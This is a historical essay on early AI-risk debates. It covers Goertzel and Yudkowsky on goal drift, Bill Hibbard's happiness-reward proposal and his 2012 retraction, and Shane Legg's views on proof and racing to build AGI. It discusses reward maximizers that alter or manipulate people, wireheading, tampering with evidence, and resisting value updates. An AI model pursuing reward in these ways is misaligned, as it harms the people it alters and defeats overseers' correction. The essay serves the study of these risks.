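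Yudkowsky replied that random drift was the wrong way to think about a mind that makes choices, and that designers who saw self-improvement that way would overlook whatever made it more than drift. He was arguing that, in the earlier illustration, something would correct the losses. But his reply described how a successful Friendly AI would behave, while Goertzel wanted to know how anyone could tell in advance that a design would succeed. Goertzel had no test of his own theory either, and called it speculation and intuition. In his AI box experiment that March, Yudkowsky had tried to settle a different dispute by role-play instead of argument.

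### Was takeoff speed the crux?

On May 23, 2003, during an SL4 argument over Bill Hibbard's criticism of the Singularity Institute, Goertzel wrote that the most important division was between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. A soft takeoff would leave time for safeguards such as peer review and government regulation, while much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

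The speed of takeoff did matter to both men's proposals. Goertzel's idea of using human company to keep an AI's values stable can work only if the AI changes slowly enough for people to influence it. His proposed experiments on chimpanzee-level AIs help only if researchers can finish them before something much smarter arrives. He would have had to reconsider both ideas if he had become convinced that takeoff would last hours, while a Yudkowsky convinced that it would last decades would have had less reason to insist that the first version contain no fatal error.

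But agreeing on speed would not have settled how hard it is to specify goals. Hibbard expected a gap of years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, yet he thought unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. A few days after Goertzel's message, Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a badly specified goal would appear to work until it was powerful enough to carry out that goal. A slow takeoff would give builders longer to watch such a machine, but they might see only good behavior. Goertzel's worry about drift also applies at any speed, because the errors depend on how many times the AI revises itself.

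The two also disagreed about what an AI should value. Yudkowsky wanted to preserve "humaneness", roughly the parts of human nature that people would endorse on reflection. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) objected that most people would include belief in God, which he considered ethically undesirable. Takeoff speed was a crux for how much builders could leave to learn along the way, but no discovery about it could have resolved this disagreement over values.

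### What moved

Goertzel's view of takeoff speed changed little, if at all. In his 2002 essay, he called a hard takeoff plausible and said that its "mere plausibility" made the question of AI morality more urgent. This is close to Yudkowsky's second aim, since it treats a possibility as a reason to prepare. But Goertzel used "hard takeoff" for estimates ranging from minutes to years, so his 2001 guess of "years rather than hours" would already have counted as one.

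The exchange did affect what Goertzel worked on. He credited many of the ideas in the 2002 essay to discussions on SL4 and in person with Yudkowsky and Peter Voss, and wrote that "respectful disagreement" could be more stimulating than agreement. But his search for universal values was older, and Yudkowsky seems to have given him a reason to turn an existing conviction into a design. In *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), written when he had had only a few exchanges with Yudkowsky, he recalled suggesting to the Extropian list four or five years earlier that compassion was an ethical universal. In *Universal Ethics*, from October 2004, he was still looking for an ethical core that would hold for any type of mind.

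By February 2004 Goertzel had settled on a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which meant maximizing happiness, growth and choice. He defined growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He recognized that happiness and growth alone might favor replacing humans with something happier and more productive. Adding choice gave weight to people's wish to go on living but did not guarantee their survival, because an AI would have to balance the three values against each other.

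He also moved away from the risk advocates on one point. In 2001 he had expected many AIs to be hungry for computing resources. In 2004 he thought the fear that any powerful AI would seize all computing power came mainly from anthropomorphism, and that someone would probably have to program in a lust for power. He still doubted that friendliness would last, and now strongly suspected that no AI could radically improve itself while keeping humaneness as its guiding principle.

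Goertzel's stated plan became more cautious. In 2001 he had expected Webmind to start rewriting its own code within a few years. In a 2004 essay, he said such a step should wait for research with AIs below human level, followed by public discussion. If self-modifying AGI then looked too dangerous, he proposed building a "Singularity Steward", a stable AI somewhat smarter than humans that would prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology while research continued slowly. If the danger seemed acceptable compared with other risks, he proposed building AGI as fast as possible. He disliked the first option, which he called "AI Big Brother", but accepted that it might be the best one. He thanked Yudkowsky and several others for discussions behind the essay, but didn't say who or what had persuaded him that self-modification should wait.

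Goertzel's conduct changed least. The plan began with the research he was already doing, and he kept building Novamente. The friendliness goal of March 2002 is weak evidence of a safeguard, because the system could not yet recognize human happiness. By 2004 he was describing joy, growth and choice as possible goals for Novamente.

Even then, Goertzel was not sure he fully understood Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky had told him that a draft of the 2004 essay did not do the theory justice, so Goertzel criticized a similar theory of his own making, which he called "Humane AI". Yudkowsky's position was also changing. He revised his account of Friendliness in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in May 2004, and joked that the new version should last until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight".

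Yudkowsky had moved closer to Goertzel's view of how little anyone knew. By the end of 2002 he had lost the confidence he showed in May, though he did not credit Goertzel for the change. He turned to theory, while Goertzel wanted to build simpler AIs and learn from them. Neither approach soon settled whether goals survive self-modification. In August 2008, Goertzel described a new paper on the question and said he "certainly didn't answer" it (Goertzel, 2008). He returned to the question in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024).

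## Hibbard's plan for safe AI and his retraction of it, 2001–2012

In September 2012 Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist who had argued with Yudkowsky on SL4, wrote in a short published note that his plan for safe AI contained an error that would lead a machine to alter people instead of helping them. He had defended the plan, with revisions, for eleven years, and had rejected much the same objection when other people raised it in 2003 and 2006.

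### A machine rewarded by happiness

Hibbard (2001) first published the plan in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and did not think that rules would restrain them, because rules are ambiguous. He pictured a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted to give the machines the right motives instead. Animals learn from rewards such as food and punishments such as pain. Hibbard proposed that machines learn in the same way, with human happiness as the reward and human unhappiness as the punishment.

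Hibbard proposed that designers first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the finished recognizer into a much more intelligent machine as its source of reward. The intelligent machine would also learn to predict the future, so it would work toward both the happiness it observed and the happiness it expected people to have later.

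Hibbard anticipated that a machine built to maximize average happiness might do better at its goal if unhappy people died. He therefore suggested modeling its values on a mother's love for her children, in which each child counts and the neediest gets the most attention. He also warned against giving a machine any interests of its own.

From the beginning, Hibbard accepted that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but he disagreed with the risk advocates about how hard it is to specify good ones. He thought machine learning could do most of the specifying, and that it would be harder to get the owners of powerful machines to use the resulting goals.

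### The quarrel on SL4, May 2003

On May 9, 2003, Hibbard posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to SL4 and the AGI list. His first objection to the guidelines, which came from the Singularity Institute (SIAI), was political. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the corporations and governments that owned the computers would choose the AIs' values. He expected these owners to choose profit or military power unless a public movement forced them, through regulation, to protect everyone. He also complained that the guidelines relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good", which rich organizations could define to suit themselves.

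Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it fair ones, while anyone who didn't would cause a disaster whatever values they intended, so he saw "nothing to fight over". He conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete and lacked the definitions Hibbard wanted. He also listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, including that AI morality is easy and that government workers could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard replied that he had never called safe AI easy, and pointed out that government workers already regulate nuclear power.

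Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said that no advocate of regulation had yet managed to do this. Hibbard replied on May 29 with a draft. It required any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed at 10^15 operations per second, to have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. To enforce this, he suggested a government project like the Manhattan Project, or licensed private projects with inspectors on their design teams. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless the owner had an inspection certificate. He admitted that he had no experience with regulation and that professionals would have to improve the draft.

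The draft also specified an exact reward, which Yudkowsky criticized the same day. He objected that "euphoride", an imaginary drug that makes people blissful, would satisfy it, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The mannequins exploit a mistake in the recognizer, which counts happy faces where there are no people. The drug would work even with a recognizer that made no mistakes, because it makes real people happy, but it does so by changing the people rather than improving their lives.

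Durant Schoon, a subscriber who sided with Yudkowsky, had already raised the second problem on May 14, with a joke about people "invaded by nano-serotonin-reuptake-inhibiting-bliss-bots". Hibbard replied that drugs bring only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this and aim for the long term. He gave Yudkowsky a similar answer on May 30, writing that a baby starts out liking warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love its mother as its mind develops. He expected a machine to learn similarly that happiness comes from family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

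This answer is reasonable for ordinary drugs, which wear off and do damage, but it does not cover a lasting treatment, which a superintelligence might well find. The comparison with his marriage is also doubtful, because Hibbard presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, while the machine in his draft would have cared only about the equivalent of that sound.

### Smiley faces, June 2006

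Hibbard revised the design in 2004. The recognizer, previously fixed, would keep learning what human happiness looks like, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognized as human. In June 2006, however, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book Bostrom was editing, in which he quoted the 2001 version as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence built that way would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He also told a story about a US Army neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks that had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

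On June 5 Hibbard complained to Yudkowsky that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, that a recognizer built in the age of superintelligence would read faces better than any human, and that the chapter ignored his newer work. He made the point about faces more forcefully in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), where he wrote that the passage assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". Other builders argued more generally that a superintelligence would understand what its designers meant.

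Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer on June 12. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile, as even a simple program can tell that two pictures differ. But he argued that sorting pictures into "happy human" and "everything else" takes a rule that the pictures themselves do not contain. Suppose the designers train a recognizer on three human smiles, labeled as good examples, and on dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled as bad ones. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these examples, but so does a rule that also accepts smileys. The designers cannot see which rule the machine has learned until it encounters a smiley, and by then it may be powerful enough to make trillions of them. Greater intelligence does not help, because the machine has made no factual error.

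The charge of contradiction therefore fails, because a machine could know that smileys are not people and still receive reward for making them. But the argument does not show that this particular failure is likely. Designers who had read Yudkowsky's chapter could include smileys, dolls and mannequins among the bad examples, and Hibbard's 2004 recognizer could keep learning. Yudkowsky objected to the 2004 design that the machine might replace human agreement with tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Whether the machine would count the speakers as agreement again depends on a rule that the designers cannot see.

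On June 7 Hibbard had challenged Yudkowsky to demonstrate something more general, that reinforcement learning must fail at either intelligence or friendliness. If Yudkowsky could only give an example, Hibbard wanted it to use a strong version of the plan that met six conditions. The machine would recognize humans and their emotions as accurately as any human and would keep relearning how. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to increase or reduce their number, and it would give more weight to unhappiness. It would also learn what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another.

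Yudkowsky called this "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", but another subscriber, Robin Lee Powell, took up the strong version. In the thread Yudkowsky's draft had started, Powell wrote that the machine could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that he meant long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. Powell said that in that case the machine would switch on the "satisfaction centers". Hibbard asked why it would do something that Powell himself could see people would not want. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI "only cares about what makes people happy".

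Powell pointed out nearly the same error that Hibbard admitted six years later. He assumed that the machine's recognition was perfect and objected to the reward. Hibbard answered that what people say is part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account. But a machine that can change how satisfied people are can presumably also change what they say about it. The 2004 revision may have made this problem worse, because it let people whom the machine had altered help decide what counted as happiness.

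The exchange produced two small changes. Hibbard withdrew the idea of hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure it would inevitably have led to disaster. Yudkowsky had asked whether he now thought the old plan would destroy the world, and Hibbard did not say that it would. Yudkowsky agreed to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply.

### Reward maximizers and value learners

The 2012 note cites a page of Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". It does not credit Yudkowsky, Schoon or Powell. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, receives a reward from its environment at each step. Hibbard wrote in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that Hutter had discussed the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might increase the reward by manipulating or threatening them.

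The reason is easier to see in a formula. Let a history, h, be a complete record of what the agent does and observes. Let P(h | a) be the probability of that history if the agent takes action a, and let R(h) be the total reward in it. A reward maximizer chooses the action with the highest score:

score of a = sum over all h of P(h | a) × R(h)

The formula has no term for human welfare, so how the agent treats people matters only through its effect on R(h), even when the designers meant the reward to represent welfare.

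Dewey presented his paper in August 2011 at AGI-11, the fourth of the builders' annual conferences. He argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Because people have other goals, such agents would often work against them. He proposed the value learner as an alternative. As the explanatory post *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, a value learner starts with a range of possible utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities as it gains experience. If U is one of those functions and P(U | h) is its probability given everything in history h, then:

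score of a = sum over all h of P(h | a) × [sum over all U of P(U | h) × U(h)]

The agent rates each possible future according to each utility function, giving more weight to the functions that the evidence supports. It has no reward signal to seize. The designers have to decide what counts as evidence.

An invented example shows how the two agents differ. A machine looks after a hundred people and measures their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If it serves them well, they will express a satisfaction of 0.8. It could instead operate on their brains, with a 90% chance of making them permanently and sincerely satisfied with whatever happened to them, which would score 1, and a 10% chance of failing, which would score 0. A reward maximizer would operate, because the operation's expected score is 0.9.

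A value learner might weigh two candidate utility functions. The first measures the satisfaction people express, and gives 0.8 to serving them and 0.9 to altering their brains. The second measures whether people get the lives they wanted before the machine intervened, and gives 0.8 to serving them and 0 to altering them. If the evidence makes the second function 90% likely to be right, serving people still scores 0.8, but altering them scores only 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so the machine leaves their brains alone.

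The result depends on the rule for evidence. Suppose the designers also let the machine learn from what people say after the operation, and the altered people all insist that only satisfaction matters. If their testimony raised the probability of the first function to 95%, altering people would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and the machine would perform the operation after all. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this as a separate danger, in which an agent shifts the evidence toward utility functions that are easier to satisfy. Dewey's proposal removed the incentive to seize a reward signal, but designers still had to stop the machine from tampering with its evidence.

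Hibbard gave two papers and a talk at AGI-11, and his first response was to a paper from the conference by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and argued that a reinforcement learner would use the box to get the maximum reward at every step. Researchers call such behavior wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centers of their brains.

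By November 2011 Hibbard had written *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which defines utility by the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent would gain nothing from using the box, because its model would show that the world had not improved. According to the 2016 paper, certain utility functions of this type do remove the incentive for self-delusion, but basing utility on the state of the world does not guarantee this in general. Even when Hibbard's repair prevents self-delusion, it does not protect people from the machine, because people whom the machine has altered are a real part of the world.

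### The dialogue with Muehlhauser, April–July 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the executive director of the Singularity Institute, began a written discussion with Hibbard on April 8, 2012. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, started from six statements that Goertzel and Wang had already accepted in slightly different wording:

1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it.
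2. People can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course, because powerful technologies can destroy it, people often act against their own interests, and they are unlikely to halt progress voluntarily.
4. AGI is likely this century.
5. AGI will change the world enormously. It brings existential and other serious risks, but if people handle it well, it may do them more good than anything else ever will.
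6. A good outcome will take careful effort.

Hibbard had asked for the words "and other serious risks" because extinction was not his main fear. Muehlhauser thought the statements implied that people should speed up safety research and slow down research on AI's capabilities. Hibbard agreed about speeding up safety research but thought it impossible to slow down capabilities research, since businesses, investors, politicians, armies and medical researchers all wanted more capable AI. Muehlhauser replied that a few people did the most promising AGI work, and that it might be possible to change their minds. His precedents included Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the atomic bomb project, and Yudkowsky.

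They disagreed most about human values. Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser answered that "capability does not imply motivation", a distinction Bostrom had put to Yudkowsky in 1998. Muehlhauser thought that getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

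Hibbard then narrowed his claim to extinction. He argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so a broad range of methods for turning human values into a utility function would produce a machine that avoided it. Muehlhauser read this as a claim about "almost any" attempt to combine human preferences. He objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, that some philosophers think it would be better if nobody existed, and that designers would still have to tell a very powerful and very literal machine what counts as a human.

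The first two objections weaken Hibbard's claim only a little, because a utility function can rank extinction very low without ranking it last. The third is more serious. Hibbard was describing how a utility function would rank extinction if it captured human values reasonably well, and Muehlhauser doubted that early attempts would capture them at all. Hibbard replied that he had not meant "almost any". He withdrew the word "broad" and changed the lowest possible value to nearly the lowest. He said the question was how narrow a target designers had to hit to avoid extinction, and Muehlhauser agreed. Their disagreement depended on the answer, but neither had a way to measure the target. Muehlhauser added that people would hate many futures in which humans survived.

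Muehlhauser and Hibbard ended their debate on good terms in July. Muehlhauser was "still unsure how much we disagree". Hibbard had said in April that the difference came down to intuition, since he had no proof that the technical problem was solvable. One reader thought they had been talking past each other, while another found the debate "really constructive".

Hibbard knew Dewey's paper by then. On April 20 he told Muehlhauser that it demonstrated problems with reinforcement learning, and that designers could avoid them by using utility functions that do not depend on rewards from the environment. He did not yet apply this point to his own 2001 plan.

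### The retraction and the new design

Hibbard (2012) retracted the plan that September in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that the machine would maximize its reward "by modifying humans" so that it could satisfy them more easily. The retraction also covered the versions he had published in 2004 and 2008. In 2006 he had relied on the difference between pleasure and long-term life satisfaction, but he now accepted that this did not help, since a machine could also alter people until they needed very little for long-term satisfaction.

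*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard's paper for the AGI-12 conference, replaced his earlier plan with a proposal to build an AI in two stages. The first stage learns a model of the world but takes no action. It still needs examples of what happens when machines act, so many separate programs supply them. Each program talks to only one person, so it never learns enough about society to be dangerous. The second stage acts, using the model to work out how much people would value each possible future.

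Hibbard's 2014 book spells out the protection against altering people. The machine must not ask how the people of the future would rate their lives, because it could change those people. It asks how people as they are now would rate that future:

unsafe: value of a future = rating by the people who would live in it

safer: value of a future = rating by those people as they are today

In the invented example, the patients would rate the operation before it took place, and most would presumably give it a very low score.

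This protection has a drawback, because people's values change and Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe if machines ran the world according to outdated ones. He therefore wanted the AI to relearn human values periodically. He recognized that a machine that maximizes its current utility function may try to prevent the next update, and the book proposes a further change to the architecture to deal with that. He also conceded that nobody could compute his equations exactly and that designers would have to approximate them.

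Hibbard did not concede the smiley-face objection in his 2012 note. He wrote that his 2006 reply had explained the error in that objection, and that his admission of the "true error" now made it moot. This was consistent, because the smiley-face objection is that the recognizer will make mistakes, while the error he admitted would ruin even a machine whose recognizer made none. Yudkowsky had put both objections into a single sentence in 2003, and Hibbard eventually accepted the one about the drug but still rejected the one about mannequins.

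But he was probably too quick to call the question moot. The new design depends on a learned model that predicts how people would rate futures unlike anything they have seen. Yudkowsky's point that rules can agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere applies to that model too, although designers could at least check some of its predictions by asking real people.

### Why the objection worked this time

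Hibbard's actions changed along with his belief. His new design won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best paper on AGI safety at AGI-12, held in Oxford that December, as Hobson (2012) reports in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*. The same month he became a research associate of the institute, which he had spent years criticizing. He and Muehlhauser published an article together in 2014. The prize and the appointment came after the retraction, so they cannot have caused it, though his relations with the institute had been improving since April.

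Dewey's 2011 objection was more general than the earlier ones, and this probably mattered most. In 2006 Hibbard had said that he would be persuaded by a demonstration that did not depend on a weak example. Dewey's argument met that standard fairly well because it applied to any agent that maximizes reward, and Hibbard could not answer it by making the recognizer more accurate. Powell's argument was almost as general, but he made it in a few lines of email and in terms of pleasure centers, which led to a discussion of what happiness is.

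Dewey also wrote in the formal language that Hibbard had adopted. Hibbard's list of his writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes papers on formal measures of intelligence from 2009 onward, and he told Muehlhauser that the AGI conferences had become respectable places to publish the mathematics of AGI. But formal language cannot be the whole explanation, because Hutter's remark had been in print since 2005 and Hibbard cited an article by Legg and Hutter during the smiley-face quarrel. Either he had not read that page of Hutter's book or he did not see it as a criticism of his own plan.

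The tone had also changed. In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that his design was "invariably fatal", and in 2006 he wanted to print Hibbard's old idea as a warning to others. Hibbard was no gentler, accusing the institute of contempt for ordinary people and comparing it to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. He asked Yudkowsky not to associate him with "trivial failure". As long as the public example was a galaxy of smiley faces, admitting any error might have looked like admitting that one. Dewey's paper allowed him to concede a general problem with reinforcement learning, one he shared with many respected researchers. He also had a replacement design ready, so he could still hope for a technical solution.

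Hostility to the risk organizations does not explain the delay, since Dewey was affiliated with the Singularity Institute when he wrote the paper and later worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In that sense a risk advocate did persuade a builder, though with help from Hutter, who was not a risk advocate. By 2014 Hibbard also gave Yudkowsky some credit, writing in his book that Yudkowsky had been "at the forefront of warning about this kind of danger".

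These explanations are inferences, because the note cites where the problem was described but doesn't explain how Hibbard came to see it. He may just have needed time. It is also impossible to separate the effect of Dewey's paper from that of the dialogue with Muehlhauser, which ended two months before the retraction.

### The fear that did not change

Hibbard's main worry was the same before and after his retraction. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), he argued that people's roughly equal intelligence supports social equality, and that intelligent machines could end both. He called for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives. In May 2006, in an email headed *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), he asked whether the Singularity Institute intended to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to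 react". If not, he wanted to know how it could enforce a safe design without a government.

Hibbard told Muehlhauser in 2012 that he was more worried about an AI that learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everyone else for their benefit than about one that failed to learn human values. His retraction did not affect this concern, because a perfect solution to the technical problem would make such an AI more useful to its owners. Muehlhauser wrote that he shared the concern and was not sure which problem was harder. His reply was friendlier than Yudkowsky's "nothing to fight over", but it does not show that Yudkowsky had changed his mind.

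Hibbard kept making this argument after he joined the institute. In 2016 he wrote that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones, and he campaigned for companies to disclose what their systems were for and how they worked. He also remained proud of his technical work. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), he noted that his prize-winning paper had been largely forgotten, and took the similar ideas in a new book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell as "a form of vindication".

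## Shane Legg and the founding of DeepMind, 2006–2014

By 2008 Shane Legg thought that AGI might kill everyone, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind to build it. He accepted most of the risk advocates' argument but rejected their conclusion that safety work had to come first. He first disagreed with them over what anyone could prove about an intelligent machine.

### The limits of proof, 2006

Legg wrote *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) during his doctorate under Marcus Hutter. The paper is about programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next digit. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, or of a program, is the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

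Powerful predictors have to be complex. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which every term is the opposite of the predictor's guess. A copy of the predictor with an instruction to flip every guess can generate that sequence, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A program that learns every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more.

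Suppose mathematicians could prove that a particular program has this ability. A short program could then list all possible proofs, stop at the first one that establishes the ability for some predictor, and print that predictor. It would need only a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about 20 binary digits when n is a million. But the predictor it printed would have a complexity of about a million, and a short program cannot print anything that complex. So above some value of n, no such proof exists, even though the predictors do. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which some true statements have no proof.

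Legg also sketched an argument on his blog that nobody could prove an AGI friendly. Ten years later, the blogger Artir (2016) recalled the sketch in *On the Possible Futility of Friendly AI Research* and wrote that in the end it "wasn't solid". A commenter on that post, jsevillamol, reconstructed the main idea from Legg's outline: proving that a machine is both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, which incompleteness rules out.

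The commenter also identified the gap in this argument. Designers could try to prove the conditional claim that if the machine is powerful, it is safe. Similarly, an engineer can prove that an elevator will never move with its doors open without proving that it will reach the top floor. People also don't usually ask for proof before they trust a machine. The commenter was confident that his laptop would not burst into flames, though he had no proof.

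Yudkowsky expected more of an impossibility proof. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him describing two results that would qualify. One would show that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times and keep its aims knowably stable with a low total chance of failure. The other would show that nobody can reliably tie those aims to the results the programmers intended as the AI's picture of the world changes. Legg's theorem establishes neither, because it concerns proofs of predictive power. Designers could still choose an unusual machine because its goals are easy to analyze.

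Part of Legg's doubt still holds after the correction. A Friendly AI is supposed to bring about good outcomes as well as avoid bad ones, so a proof that it will succeed may have to establish something about its abilities. Legg could therefore give up his general proof and still suspect that people would build AGI long before they had a theory of how to make it safe.

### The argument about finishing first, 2008

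Legg raised this practical doubt in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the essay in which Yudkowsky explained why he had stopped planning to write code. He understood that Yudkowsky planned to find an extremely robust solution to the Friendly AI problem and only then build a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky for two reasons. First, someone who works on friendliness without a concrete design will probably miss important things. Second, solving the friendliness problem will probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so someone who solves it before starting to build is unlikely to be the first to build one.

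Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is "no point in getting there faster" unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. He conceded part of Legg's first point, since work on AGI might produce a technical insight that helps with friendliness. But he thought people should do such work only to learn, and he called even that dangerous.

Yudkowsky praised Nesov's reply and added that friendliness was not a separate problem. "Do the right thing" was "not a module, it is the AI", so a friendly design would differ from an ordinary one throughout. He wrote that he had already solved a few basic problems and saw other builders going ahead without understanding even those. Legg answered that this did not change his point, which was that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

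Legg then summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that would almost certainly kill everyone and whose makers had never considered safety.

A simple formula shows where the two sides disagreed. Let q be the chance that a careful project finishes first, s the chance that its machine is safe, and r the chance that a rival's machine is safe. Then:

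chance of a good outcome = q × s + (1 − q) × r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any AGI built by rivals has a 1% chance of being safe. Under Legg's plan, a project works on AGI and safety together. It has a 30% chance of finishing first and a 20% chance of being safe if it does, so the chance of a good outcome is about 6.7%. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a project solves safety first. It has only a 2% chance of finishing first but a 90% chance of being safe if it does, which gives about 2.8%. Legg's plan is better on these numbers. But if his project has only a 2% chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome falls to about 1.3% and Yudkowsky's plan is better.

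Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether moderate care makes a machine moderately safe. Legg assumed that it helps. Yudkowsky thought there are so many more ways to fail than to succeed that a partly understood design is about as dangerous as a careless one. The formula also treats the rivals as fixed, but a new competitor could make them hurry and lower r. That would weaken the case for Legg's plan even if he was right about partial care.

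Nesov thought a plan with a known 1% chance of success would already count as a Friendly AI design, though a poor one, and that people should use it if disaster were otherwise 99.9% likely. He and Legg agreed in principle that a desperate situation could justify a gamble. They disagreed about whether the situation was that desperate and whether a builder could know the odds. Neither changed his position in the exchange.

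### The 2009 talk and the 2011 interview

On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. According to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), the last of its 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario". Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a quadrillion operations per second, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms for "deep belief networks", a type of neural network with many layers, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. He had asked several scientists who studied the brain's reward system whether they would understand it before 2020, and they typically said well before then.

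Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and that those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than desktop machines. He also thought there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

Wood considered two responses. One was to move research effort from AGI to Friendly AI, which seemed very hard because independent groups were working in many countries. The other was to hope that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. Less than a year later, Legg started an AGI company.

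The scenario was fairly accurate. Companies were racing to develop powerful neural networks by the early 2020s, although these were language models rather than copies of the brain's architecture. The prediction about safety was also correct. In a 2023 profile, TIME reported that Legg put the chance of solving the problem by 2028 at 70%, so he thought it was still unsolved.

Legg gave his most detailed answers in 2011, in a written interview for LessWrong, part of a series with AI researchers. Assuming no global catastrophe, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. On 31 December, he wrote that his prediction was unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely date of 2025. The two statements don't quite match, because he described a distribution with a long tail of late dates, whose mean should be later than its 50% point. He also expected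 an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all mostly learned.

His answer about human extinction was much less precise. Asked how likely badly done AI was to cause it, he wrote that people would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

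Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He wanted much more money spent on the problem, although he thought the main obstacle was cultural and that more money might make things worse. He was less sure than Yudkowsky about a hard takeoff. He expected the human team that understood the first human-level machine to scale it well beyond human ability, and he thought the machine was likely to improve itself only after that. Further progress might then be very fast, or it might prove impossible.

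When the interviewer asked whether researchers should solve friendliness before AGI, Legg said it was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He thought abstract analysis of a human-level machine's safety would be very shaky because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how such a machine would work, though he allowed that some theoretical work was useful. He was repeating his first argument from 2008, and he was now running a company that acted on it. One reader objected that people can study a range of possible designs and check that all of them are safe before building any.

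Legg's prediction that AGI would arrive around 2028 did not come from the debate. He told TIME that he first made it more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took it seriously enough to return to university in 2003. He has barely changed it since, and in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he still gave a 50% chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028.

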